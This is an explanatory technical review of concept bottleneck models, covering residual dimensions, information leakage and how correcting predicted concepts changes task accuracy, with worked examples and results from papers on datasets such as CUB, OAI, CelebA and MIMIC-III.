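# Residual dimensions in concept bottleneck models: task accuracy and the effect of correcting concepts

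## Concept bottlenecks, missing concepts and corrections

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that reaches its answer in two stages. It first predicts a list of named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing or the presence of a bone spur in a knee X-ray. It then predicts the answer from that list alone. A person can read the list, correct a wrong entry and get a new answer. Ordinary image classifiers don't allow this, because the numbers in their inner layers have no labels.

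The design works well when the list of concepts covers everything the answer depends on, but often it doesn't. Designers then pass extra, unlabelled numbers, called the residual, to the second stage, and accuracy recovers. However, if the second stage can get the answer from the residual, correcting a concept may not change the output.

### The model of 2020

Systems from 2009 for recognising faces and animals used human-chosen attributes as an intermediate step, but end-to-end networks, which map pixels straight to an answer, soon overtook them. Using readable concepts came to seem to require some loss of accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea its present form and showed that this loss could be small.

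Concept bottleneck models are trained on triples of an input x (the pixels of an image), a vector c of k true concept values, and the correct answer y. A concept predictor g maps x to k predicted concepts, ĉ = g(x). A task predictor f, usually far smaller, maps ĉ to the answer, so the whole model computes f(g(x)) and f receives information about x only through ĉ. Such a model is easy to build from an existing network by resizing one layer to k units and adding a loss that trains each unit to match its concept's label.

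The concept loss L_C measures the distance between predicted and true concepts, and the task loss L_Y measures the distance between predicted and true answers. Koh and colleagues combined the two losses in three ways.

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to the true concepts c. The task predictor meets predicted concepts only at test time.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to whatever g predicts, mistakes included.
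- Joint training fits both at once by minimising L_Y + λL_C, where the number λ sets the weight of the concepts. As λ shrinks towards zero the model turns into an ordinary network; as λ grows it approaches sequential training.

On a task with 200 bird species, the joint model got 19.9% of test images wrong, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network with a layer of the same width. Independent and sequential training did worse, at about 24%. On knee X-rays, where the answer is an arthritis grade from 0 to 3, the sequential and joint models had a root mean square error of 0.418, lower than the ordinary network's 0.441.

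### One bird, from pixels to species

In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, g is an Inception-v3 image network that takes a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels and returns 112 scores. Each score is for one yes-or-no concept, such as black wings, medium size or large size, and a squashing function can turn it into a probability. The task predictor f is a single linear layer. For each of the 200 species, it multiplies the 112 scores by learned weights and adds up the results. The model predicts the species with the highest total.

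*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that assigns high scores to black plumage, a black beak and medium size, and predicts "crow". If someone changes the size from medium to large and leaves the other concepts alone, the prediction may become "raven". Corrections like this are useful when a person can judge a concept but doesn't know the answer, and someone who saw the bird could easily know that it was large without knowing its species.

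A correction, which the papers call a concept intervention, replaces a predicted concept with its true value at test time. The scores that f receives have no fixed maximum, so no number obviously stands for "yes". Koh and colleagues set the score to its 95th percentile over the training images when the concept is true, and to its 5th percentile when it is false. They also correct related concepts as a group, so "large" goes up and "medium" goes down in one step. Then f recomputes its totals without the concept predictor running again. The raven's total changes by its weight on each of those two concepts times the change in that concept's score, added together. The crow's total changes in the same way, using its own weights.

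Correcting a concept changes a number inside the model and doesn't imply that the concept causes the outcome. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve the arthritis grade it predicts, because swelling is good evidence of arthritis.

### Measuring what corrections do

To measure how much corrections help, researchers usually simulate an expert who knows the true value of every concept, and plot an intervention curve of task accuracy as more concepts are corrected. For instance, *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) plots accuracy against the fraction of concepts corrected, choosing the concepts at random. The left end of the curve shows the model's accuracy without corrections, and the right end shows its accuracy when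 every named concept has its true value. A flat curve means that corrections don't change accuracy, and a falling one means that they reduce it.

Intervenability is how far accuracy rises along that curve. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned this into a formula, the expected value of

L_Y(f(ĉ), y) − L_Y(f(c′), y),

where c′ is the concept vector after editing. The formula subtracts the loss after the edit from the loss before it, so a larger number means more useful corrections. The expectation runs over the data and over a chosen way of picking edits. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, use a stricter notion, on which accuracy has to rise steadily as the number of corrected concepts grows. The two can disagree. A curve that dips and then climbs well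 above its starting point may do fine on the average and still fail the stricter test. Since a model can have hundreds of concepts and a busy user will check a handful, the early part of the curve matters most in practice.

In the experiments of Koh and colleagues the gains were large. Correcting two of the ten concepts in the knee model cut its error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But the gains depended on things that ordinary accuracy figures do not reveal:

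- The independently trained knee model was slightly worse than the others when left alone and better than them once all ten concepts were correct. That makes sense, because its task predictor had trained on true concepts, and true concepts are what a correction supplies.
- A joint knee model with a very small λ (0.01) went the other way: giving it the true concepts slightly raised its error. Its concept units had drifted from their labels in order to serve the task.
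- Swapping the three-layer task predictor for a linear one made corrections less effective, though accuracy before correction was similar. Koh and colleagues could not say why.

Thus, even in a model with no residual, good task and concept accuracy do not guarantee that corrections will work.

### When the concepts leave something out

The standard way to say that a list of concepts is missing something uses mutual information. The mutual information of two variables, written I(A; B), is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero only if the two are independent. The usual unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. The conditional version, I(Y; X | C), is what the input X still tells about the answer Y for someone who already knows every true concept in C. A concept set is incomplete when

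I(Y; X | C) > 0.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, frames completeness this way, as a value close to zero. Verghese and colleagues use a neighbouring condition, H(Y | C) > 0, which means that some uncertainty about the answer remains once the concepts are known. The difference between the two is whatever uncertainty would survive even a perfect reading of the image:

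I(Y; X | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | X, C).

The definitions agree when the image determines the label, because the last term is then zero. If the label is partly noise, only the first definition measures what a better model could recover from the image.

For example, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The classes fall into 20 superclasses of five, which served as the named concepts. Knowing that a picture shows a large carnivore still leaves a choice between bear, leopard, lion, tiger and wolf. A blind guess is right 1% of the time among all 100 classes and 20% of the time among those five. A task predictor that receives only the true superclass therefore can't exceed 20% accuracy, however much it is trained. If the classes are equally common, identifying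 one takes about 6.6 bits, of which the superclass supplies 4.3 and the other 2.3 are missing. The paper's plain bottleneck scored 20% with true superclasses and 11% with its own predicted ones.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that missing concepts are the normal case outside constructed examples. Concept labels cost money, and nobody can list in advance every property that a future task will need. For example, a model meant to recognise reptiles will struggle if no one thought to label scales. Generating the concepts automatically with large pretrained models does not seem to solve the problem, since bottlenecks built that way still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks. The general point looks right, although some of that gap could come from badly predicted concepts instead of missing ones.

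### The datasets

Four datasets turn up again and again in this research, two of them in both a full and a cut-down version.

| Dataset | Inputs | Answer | Named concepts | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 11,788 bird photographs | 200 species | 112 | Yes, by construction |
| CUB, reduced | the same | the same | 22 | No |
| OAI | 36,369 knee X-ray records | arthritis grade, 4 levels | 10 | Nearly |
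| AwA2 | 37,322 animal photographs | 50 animals | 85 | Yes, by construction |
| AwA2, reduced | the same | the same | 9 | No |
| CelebA | about 16,900 face photographs | 256 classes | 6 | No, by design |

Many results rest on CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds). Crowdworkers who were not birders labelled each photograph with 312 attributes, and they often disagreed, for example about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues resolved the disagreements by majority vote within each species, so if more than half the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings. They then kept the 112 attributes that hold for at least ten species. All birds of a species now have the same concept labels, and each species has a different set of labels. The 112 values together therefore identify the species, which makes the full concept set complete by construction.

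The completeness of the concepts is due more to how the photos were labelled than to the birds themselves. Zabounidis and colleagues also trained a plain bottleneck on the original photo-by-photo labels. When given the true values of those labels, it identified 37% of the birds, compared with 99% for the majority-vote labels. Majority voting also makes corrections look more effective, because a "true" concept value on CUB describes the species, so each correction reveals part of the answer. Koh and colleagues also call their own CUB results optimistic, because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and real birds of one species do not all look alike. They reduce the problem by not supplying values for body parts hidden in the photograph.

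For the reduced version of CUB, researchers sort the 112 concepts into 28 groups, such as wing colour or size, and keep seven groups at random, which leaves 22 concepts. The photographs and the 200 species stay the same, so CUB is useful for comparing the same model with and without the removed concepts.

The OAI data come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of patients who have knee arthritis or are at high risk of it. Each record is one knee of one patient at one visit, and the concepts are radiologists' readings of features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Each X-ray has its own concept labels, so two knees of the same grade can have different concepts. In tests by Zabounidis and colleagues, a plain bottleneck given the true readings predicts 96% of grades correctly, so the concepts leave out little of the information needed to predict the grade.

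As in CUB, each kind of animal in AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2) has a fixed attribute profile; the reduced version keeps nine of the 85 attributes. For the CelebA task, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose the eight most evenly split of the 40 yes-or-no attributes that come with a set of celebrity photographs. Each combination of the eight is a class, which gives 2⁸ = 256 classes. The model gets labels for only six of the attributes. The correct values of these six leave four possible classes for each face, so a model using only these values would be right about a quarter of the time if the two hidden attributes were independent and evenly split.

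### A second path to the answer

The obvious remedy for a missing concept is to find it and label it. When that costs too much, the alternative is to give the task predictor a second input. In the notation of Zabounidis and colleagues, the model becomes

ŷ = f(g(x), r(x)),

where r(x) is the residual, a vector of m numbers that the network computes from the same image without any concept labels. With m = 0 this is the plain bottleneck again. A model that feeds both named concepts and a residual to its task predictor is a hybrid bottleneck.

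Since r is computed from x, it cannot contain more information about the answer than x does. Beyond the true concepts, it can add at most I(Y; X | C), which measures how incomplete the concept set is. On CIFAR-100 this limit is 2.3 bits, enough to pick one class out of five.

However, nothing restricts the residual to that job. For example, a residual for CIFAR-100 could carry only the position of the class within its superclass, such as "third of five". The task predictor then also needs the superclass, so if the concept predictor gets the superclass wrong, correcting it fixes the answer. Another residual could carry the full identity of the class, which takes 6.6 bits. The task predictor can then work from the residual alone, and correcting the superclass may do nothing. This second residual repeats information already in the named concept, which is called duplication. Before any correction,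 the two models could be equally accurate, and the task loss does not inherently favor the first.

In 2020, Koh and colleagues suggested adding a direct side channel from input to answer when the concept set is incomplete. They warned that one could then no longer cleanly correct a single concept, because the side channel might also carry it. They proposed keeping existing concepts out of the channel by regularising it or training it against an adversary. Much of the later work follows one of these two suggestions.

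### Two places where information leaks

Leakage is information in a concept's representation, or in the residual, beyond what the concept labels carry. It can occur in a concept's own score, even in a model with no residual. Labels are yes or no, but many models predict the answer from soft concepts, which are probabilities or unbounded scores. A person would read both 0.1 and 0.4 as "no", but the difference between them can carry extra information. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, show this with a toy task in which the answer is yes if either of two concepts is true. When the concept loss has little weight, the first concept's scores cluster by the answer rather than by whether that concept is true. They measure the effect as the mutual information between the score and the answer, minus the mutual information between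 the true concept and the answer.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) gives a more direct demonstration, using datasets whose concept labels have no bearing on the answer. A bottleneck with soft concepts was still highly accurate on them. With hard concepts, which the model passes on as plain 0 or 1, accuracy fell to about 0.5, as it should when the concepts are irrelevant to the answer. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports a similar case in a dataset with no 4s or 5s, where scores for "is this a 4?" and "is this a 5?" still help to tell odd digits from even ones. Researchers disagree about whether rounding to 0 or 1 always stops such leakage. Parisini and colleagues treat leakage as impossible in a hard bottleneck with independent training, where the concept predictor is not trained on the task loss. *Promises and Pitfalls*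 argues that it may remain an issue whatever form the concepts take.

The residual is the other place that can hold extra information, and rounding the concepts does not remove it from there. Replacing a soft score with the true value erases any other information the score carried, so accuracy can fall. Correcting a concept beside a residual usually leaves the residual unchanged, so its extra information survives. This is useful if that information is the missing 2.3 bits, but it is a problem if the residual contains a second copy of the concept, which the correction does not change.

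This is also why researchers disagree about whether leakage is a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary when the concept set is incomplete, because the missing information has to get in somewhere. Parisini and colleagues respond with the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, but no concept records that. If information about the spread ends up in the score for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade also changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade. The example is a strong argument against leakage inside a concept's score, but a weaker one against a residual, where the same information would survive the correction, although the doctor still could not read it.

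For plain bottlenecks, Parisini and colleagues find that a poor intervention curve is a sure sign of leakage, but a good curve does not rule it out. Zabounidis and colleagues had already found in 2023 that models with a leaky residual can still gain from corrections. They therefore also fed the task predictor random concepts or random residuals to find out whether its answers depended on the concepts or the residual.

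## Free neurons beside the named concepts

The simplest way to add a residual is to widen the concept layer. The designer adds neurons without labels beside the ones that predict named concepts and trains them only through the task loss. Two groups published such models in 2021 and 2022, but neither reported correcting concepts. A third group corrected concepts in a model of this kind in 2022 and found that the corrections had little effect.

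### Two early designs

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues tested whether free neurons could prevent leakage. When a concept set is incomplete, joint training pushes the missing information into the scores of the named concepts. A free neuron might hold that information instead and keep it out of those scores. The idea came from concept whitening, a 2020 method that ties some directions in a network's inner layer to concepts and leaves the rest free.

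Their test used artificial data. Each example starts from three independent random numbers, x, y and z, which are equally likely to be positive or negative. The network receives seven scrambled functions of them, such as sin(x) + x. The three concepts record whether each number is positive, and the answer is yes if at least two are. Mahinpei and colleagues trained three models jointly:

- M1 has three labelled neurons, one for each concept.
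- M2 has two labelled neurons, for x and y, and nothing for z.
- M3 has the same two labelled neurons and one free neuron.

A network that received only the true concepts for x and y got 75% of answers right. That is the best possible score with those two concepts, since they agree and determine the answer half the time, and otherwise the answer depends on z and the network can only guess. M2 had the same two concepts but reached an AUC of 0.999. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) It did so because information about z had leaked into its soft scores for x and y.

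They then measured how well each single neuron predicted each concept. In M2, the neurons for x and y predicted the sign of z with an AUC of about 0.75. With the free neuron in M3, the AUCs fell to 0.68 and 0.69, close to the 0.64 and 0.66 in M1, where z has its own labelled neuron. The free neuron therefore reduced how much the neurons for x and y revealed about z, as they had hoped, but both still predicted its sign well above chance.

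The free neuron predicted z with an average AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4. Mahinpei and colleagues concluded that it does not consistently match the missing concept. That may be too pessimistic, because nothing fixes the direction of an unlabelled neuron. It could encode z perfectly in every run and still score near 1 in some runs and near 0 in others, whereas a neuron that ignored z would score about 0.5 in every run. The neuron's scores for x and y also varied a lot between runs, which suggests that it sometimes duplicated a named concept.

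*Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (Sawada and Nakamura, 2022) adds free neurons beside the named concepts to improve accuracy. A plain bottleneck can only be as wide as its list of labels, and Sawada and Nakamura argued that people also make decisions using knowledge they can't put into words. The free neurons are meant to hold this "implicit" knowledge. Sawada and Nakamura borrowed the training method for these neurons from the self-explaining neural network, a 2018 design that learns concepts without labels.

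Two features set the model apart from an ordinary hybrid. A small extra network has to tell whether a set of free-neuron values and a set of image features come from the same picture, so the free neurons must keep information about the image. The weights also change from image to image. In place of one fixed weight per concept, the model computes

score = θ(x) · c(x),

where c(x) holds all the concepts, named and free, and a second branch of the network produces the weights θ(x) from the picture.

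The CUB models used all 112 named concepts. Task error fell from 19.9% for a plain bottleneck to 18.3% with 16 free neurons and 17.7% with 144. The full CUB concept set is complete by construction, so the free neurons did not add information that the true concepts lack. They could have made up for badly predicted concepts, and the flexible weights may also have reduced the error. A version with 256 free neurons and no named concepts had an error of 19.1%, so free neurons trained this way could do the task on their own.

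In another test, Sawada and Nakamura replaced named concepts with free neurons, keeping the total at 112. The plain bottleneck's error rose sharply as it lost concepts, while the hybrid's barely changed. They also looked for the neuron that best matched each true concept. The average match fell as fast in the hybrid as in the plain model, so the free neurons were not relearning the removed concepts one by one. However, this measure can't detect a free neuron that copies a concept that still has its own labelled neuron, because the best match stays the same.

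Another test of the model used BDD-OIA, a set of driving videos for which it must predict one or more of four actions (forward, stop, left, right). The 21 concepts include a green traffic light. Adding nine free neurons raised the average F1 score for the actions, which penalises both misses and false alarms, from 0.610 to 0.658. Heat maps showed one free neuron responding to traffic signs, signals and the cars in front, so a person would find it hard to name and even harder to correct.

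The effect of correcting a named concept in this model would vary with the image, because the concept's weight varies with the image. The weights themselves also carry information from the image to the answer, and would do so even if the model had no free neurons.

### Good accuracy, weak corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran the first of these experiments to include corrections. They compared hybrids with their own concept embedding model, which gives each named concept two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and passes on a mixture weighted by the predicted probability. Correcting a concept replaces the mixture with the vector for its true state.

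To make the comparison fair, the hybrid's concept layer had the same total width as the embedding model's. The embedding model used 16 numbers per concept on the image tasks, so the hybrid had one labelled neuron and 15 free ones for each concept. On the three artificial tasks, it had 127 free neurons per concept. All the models had a linear task predictor.

| Task | Named | Free, in the hybrid | Ordinary network | Plain bottleneck | Hybrid | Concept embeddings |
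|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 2 | 254 | 99.3% | 51.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Trigonometry | 3 | 381 | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Dot | 2 | 254 | 97.6% | 48.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| CUB | 112 | 1,680 | 73.4% | 73.0% | 70.7% | 77.1% |
| CelebA | 6 | 90 | 26.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% | 30.6% |

In XOR, the answer is yes if exactly one of two concepts is true. In Trigonometry, the answer is yes if two hidden numbers have a positive sum, and the concepts are the signs of those numbers and of a third. In Dot, the answer is yes if two hidden arrows point roughly the same way, and each concept compares one arrow with a fixed direction.

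The hybrid gains most on XOR and Dot, where the plain bottleneck does no better than guessing. XOR's concepts fully determine the label, but the plain model fails because a linear predictor can't compute "exactly one of the two". The free neurons help by doing that computation earlier in the network. CelebA is a better test of incomplete concepts because two of its attributes are unlabelled, and the hybrid gained about five points there.

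On the full CUB set, the hybrid was slightly worse than the plain bottleneck, but its results were unstable, with a 95% interval from 64% to 78%. With a random quarter of the concepts (28 named neurons and 420 free ones), it reached 77.2% task accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to predict the other 84 concepts from that model's concept layer. Its average accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 94.3% in the same test on the embedding model.

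The hybrid models were accurate before any corrections, but their accuracy barely changed when randomly chosen concepts were corrected on CUB and CelebA. After several corrections, even plain bottlenecks were more accurate. Giving the predictor unbounded scores instead of probabilities made no difference.

Another simulation used an expert who gives wrong concept values. Plain bottlenecks lost accuracy quickly, while the hybrids' accuracy barely changed. Together with the flat curve for correct values, this suggests that the hybrids' task predictor made little use of the named concepts, so their robustness to a careless user may not be a strength.

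### How copies weaken a correction

This can happen even when the predictor gives a concept a weight with the right sign. Suppose the answer depends on one yes-or-no concept, c, and the predictor answers yes if its score is above zero. The total weight on c is 4 and the bias is −2, so the score is −2 when c is absent and +2 when it is present.

Now add m residual neurons, r₁ to rₘ, that each copy the predicted concept exactly. The score becomes

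−2 + w₀c + w₁r₁ + … + wₘrₘ.

All the inputs are equal before any correction, so any set of weights that adds up to 4 gives the same predictions. Training often favours small weights, usually through weight decay, which penalises the sum of their squares. A single weight of 4 has a sum of squares of 16, whereas four weights of 1 have a sum of squares of 4. The penalty is smallest when the total is spread evenly, so each input gets a weight of 4/(m + 1).

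Ridge regression, the standard linear method with a squared penalty, behaves the same way. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models*, a paper about predicting traits from genetic markers, gives the general rule that each of k identical predictors gets 1/k of the weight it would get alone.

Suppose the concept is present but the model predicts 0. The copies are also 0, and the score is −2. If a user corrects c to 1, the copies stay at 0, so the new score is −2 + 4/(m + 1).

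| Copies (m) | Weight on each input | Score before correction | Score after correction | Answer after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −2 | +2 | yes |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | undecided |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | −1 | no |
| 15 | 0.25 | −2 | −1.75 | no |

With no copies, the correction flips the answer. With one copy, it leaves the score on the boundary, and with three, the answer stays wrong. All four models make identical predictions until someone corrects a concept, so ordinary accuracy tests can't distinguish them. The example also explains why the hybrids are robust to wrong values. With three copies, wrongly changing c from 1 to 0 lowers the score from +2 to +1, so the answer is still yes.

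The example makes three assumptions, and real hybrids may break any of them.

A free neuron that tracks the concept loosely would take less of the weight than an exact copy. A copy with a larger range than the named concept leaves less weight on that concept. If one free neuron copies the concept c but runs from 0 to 3, the smallest-norm solution leaves a weight of 0.4 on c, the same as nine ordinary copies would. In the hybrids of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, the free neurons had no upper limit, while the named concepts were usually probabilities between 0 and 1.

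Free neurons that copy a concept plausibly repeat its mistakes when the same network computes both from the same image, but a free neuron could also be right when the labelled neuron is wrong. With three such neurons, the score would already be +1 before any correction, and the curve would be flat because there was nothing left to fix. This can't be the main explanation for the 2022 hybrids, since plain bottlenecks overtook them once users supplied the true concepts.

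Training favours small squared weights. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used weight decay, which penalises squared weights, but it was weak (0.00004). A penalty on the absolute size of the weights would not favour an even split, because any positive weights that add up to 4 would receive the same penalty.

In 2026 Espinosa Zarlenga compared the weights of a hybrid that had 500 free neurons with those of a plain bottleneck whose predictor had trained on true concepts. On average, the two models shared only two of the five inputs with the largest weights for a bird species, whereas two plain bottlenecks trained from different random starts shared 4.45. The hybrid's predictor had evidently moved much of its weight to other inputs, although this doesn't show that the free neurons were copies.

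The number of free neurons also seems to matter. On the reduced CUB set, with 22 named concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga found that small hybrids responded well to corrections but hybrids with 500 free neurons (about 23 per named concept) did not. On the full set of 112 concepts, where 500 free neurons is between four and five per concept, corrections still raised accuracy, though less than in a plain bottleneck. Corrections had little effect on the 2022 hybrids, which had 15 free neurons per concept, even on the full set. The ratio of free neurons to concepts can't be the whole explanation, because the residual also has to do more of the task on the reduced set.

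### Correcting concepts at random during training

If a predictor has been trained without corrections, an obvious remedy is to include some in training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' version, RandInt, replaces each predicted concept with its true value with probability 0.25 at each training step, independently of the others.

In concept embedding models, RandInt slightly reduced accuracy before correction but made corrections much more effective, with the benefit levelling off at a probability of around 0.25. When RandInt sets a concept to its true value, the task loss still trains the vector for that state. The network therefore learns a "present" vector that is useful when the concept is present, and a user who later corrects the concept to "present" selects that vector.

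Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained the hybrids with the same RandInt probability as the embedding models, but the hybrids still performed far worse once users corrected concepts. RandInt gave plain bottlenecks small gains on CUB and made them worse on CelebA. The paper's explanation is that a plain bottleneck represents each concept with a single number, so there is no second vector to train. Replacing that number acts more like dropout, which randomly switches off inputs so that a network won't depend on any one of them. When the concepts are incomplete, the predictor may learn to rely on them less.

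The copying example suggests a further reason. Replacing a predicted concept with its true value gives the predictor new information only when the prediction was wrong. The hybrid trained on a quarter of CUB's concepts predicted them with 95.3% accuracy on test images. At that rate, RandInt would change the yes-or-no value of only about 1.2% of the concepts the predictor sees (a quarter of the 4.7% predicted wrongly). Otherwise, the named concept and its copies still agree, so training does little to move the predictor's weight back to the named concept. Espinosa Zarlenga later made large hybrids correctable by training more strongly on corrections, using a heavily weighted loss on the fully corrected bottleneck.

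### A hybrid that responded

Corrections have helped at least one hybrid with ordinary training. In *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Forest, Rombach and Fink (2024) used simulated sensor readings to predict how many more flights a jet engine would last. The four concepts recorded whether the fan, the high-pressure compressor and each of two turbines had worn past a threshold. The hybrid had 60 free neurons, again 15 per concept.

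Because inspecting an engine is expensive, the researchers simulated corrections only when the model flagged a part as worn. If the inspection confirmed the wear, they set the concept to 1 and kept it there for the rest of the engine's life. This reduced the hybrid's root mean square error from 6.65 flights to 6.39, about 4%. The same procedure raised the error of plain bottlenecks, from 8.08 to 10.87 with soft concepts and from 12.50 to 13.59 with hard concepts.

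The result contradicts the flat curves of 2022 less than it first seems to. A classifier's answer changes only when its score crosses a threshold, so a weakened correction may have no effect. A predicted lifetime is continuous, so a correction with a small weight still improves it slightly. The corrections also began with a concept the model had already scored above 0.5, and they always shortened the predicted life. This helps when the model predicts too long a life, and the gain came mainly from reducing such overestimates.

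The plain soft model probably did badly because it had been using its concept scores to track the time left before failure. A gradually rising score can represent that time in a way that four yes-or-no values can't, and setting the score to 1 erases the information. Forest and colleagues saw this directly when they trained models with the fan as the only concept. On an engine with a failing turbine and a sound fan, the plain model's fan score climbed steadily from 0 to 0.5 as the engine wore out. In the hybrid, the fan score stayed low and the free neurons tracked the time left, much as Mahinpei and colleagues had hoped a spare neuron would.

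## A latent side channel with yes-or-no concepts

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez added a residual to bottlenecks with hard concepts and incomplete concept sets. The residual raised accuracy, and corrections remained about as effective as in a model that had every concept. In the same year, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reported the opposite for hybrids, whose intervention curves were flat.

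### Drawing zeros and ones

For each image x, the network gives every named concept a probability and then draws a 0 or 1 for it at random. It does the same for L latent variables, written z, which have no labels and form the residual. The task predictor p(y | c, z) receives only these zeros and ones. To classify an image, the model draws c and z 200 times and averages the predictions:

p(y | x) ≈ (1/M) Σ p(y | c⁽ᵐ⁾, z⁽ᵐ⁾), with M = 200.

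Training maximises the average over the data of

log p(c | x) + log E[p(y | c, z)],

where c holds the true concepts and the expectation E runs over draws of z from p(z | x). The first term rewards the network for giving the true concepts a high probability. The second rewards the whole model for predicting the right answer from the true concepts and the drawn z. The task predictor therefore never sees a predicted concept during training.

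Ordinary backpropagation can't pass through a random draw of 0 or 1, so Havasi and colleagues used REINFORCE, a 1992 method. It draws several versions of z and raises the probability of each in proportion to the probability the task predictor then assigns to the right answer. They chose it partly because it works well when z has few dimensions.

When a user corrects a concept, every draw uses the true value. The probabilities for z don't change because they depend only on the image. If z also encodes the wrong concept value, the correction doesn't remove it, just as in the earlier hybrids. Some later models with a joint Gaussian distribution over concepts and residual do update the residual's probabilities after a correction.

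### Letting one correction change other concepts

Most bottlenecks predict each concept separately, which causes errors when concepts depend on each other. Suppose an animal has either fur or scales, with equal probability, but never both. A model that draws the two separately, each with probability 0.5, will give the animal both in a quarter of the draws and neither in another quarter.

The autoregressive concept predictor of Havasi and colleagues avoids this by predicting concepts in a fixed order. A small network for each concept receives the image features and the values already drawn for earlier concepts, so that

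log p(c | x) = Σ log p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁).

If the model has sampled "fur", the network for scales can give scales a probability near zero. Correcting a concept also changes the probabilities of later concepts, because their networks receive the corrected value.

Earlier concepts need another step, since the model draws them before it reaches the corrected one. The model weights each draw by the probability it would have given the corrected value, and then takes a weighted average of the predictions. For example, suppose it gives fur a probability of 0.6, and gives scales a probability of 0.05 after drawing fur and 0.9 otherwise. A user then corrects "scales" to yes. Draws with fur get a weight of 0.05 and the others get 0.9, so the effective probability of fur falls from 60% to

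(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 8%.

The order of the concepts therefore matters little in principle. In a test with the order reversed, corrections still worked, with only a slight difference on the bird data.

### Accuracy without the side channel

One of the two tasks uses MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15. High scores indicate the kind of abnormal vital signs that often precede cardiac arrest. The data cover 796,250 time points from 17,289 patients, with 13 input features at each. The records have no concept labels, so Havasi and colleagues made up 22 concepts, such as "severe fever" and "mild hypotension" (low blood pressure). Each concept adds one to three points to the score. The vital signs determine only the probability of each concept, which mimics the effect of conditions missing from the records. As a result, no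 model can predict all the true concepts reliably.

The other task is CUB, which has 112 concepts. Both full concept sets are complete, so the first comparison used no side channel. In this table, an example's concepts count as correct only if the model predicts all of them correctly.

| Model | Hospital: concepts | Hospital: answer | CUB: concepts | CUB: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
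| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint bird model with λ = 0.01 clearly shows leakage, since it almost never predicts all the concepts correctly yet identifies 82.1% of the birds. The hard model beats the soft independent one by 20 points on CUB's concepts, but leakage can't explain that gap because both learn to predict concepts from the concept labels alone. Some of the gap may come from longer training, as the hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft one for 60. The hard models for CUB also had a two-layer task predictor, while the soft ones had a linear one.

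In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) tested the autoregressive model again, also without a side channel, and found smaller gains. The model identified 69.2% of the CUB birds, compared with 67.7% for a plain hard bottleneck. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it did slightly worse than the plain model, 68.9% against 69.7%. It also took 15 times as long to make predictions.

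With corrections, the autoregressive model of Havasi and colleagues can reach 100% accuracy on both tasks, because the full set of true concepts determines the answer. It had the best accuracy curve of all the models on both datasets. Corrections also raised accuracy in the plain hard model and the soft independent one, but quickly lowered it in the soft joint models.

### Corrections with the side channel

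Havasi and colleagues made the concept sets incomplete by training models on only some groups of concepts. The hospital data have five groups, one for each vital sign, and CUB has 28. The side channel had 20 latent variables for the hospital task and 100 for CUB, because larger side channels did not noticeably improve accuracy. The hard model with the side channel matched the accuracy of a soft joint model (λ = 1) that had the same concepts.

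Havasi and colleagues then corrected concepts in these models and compared the resulting curves with the curve for the autoregressive model trained on every concept. On the hospital data, the curves overlapped completely. On CUB, corrections were less effective with one or two concept groups, but the gap closed quickly as the number of groups grew. They presented this as an answer to Koh and colleagues' warning about side channels.

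### Why the corrections still worked

Every model with a side channel also had hard concepts, an autoregressive concept predictor, and a task predictor trained on true concepts. The experiments did not vary these features one at a time, so they can't show which of them kept the corrections effective, though later work narrows the possibilities.

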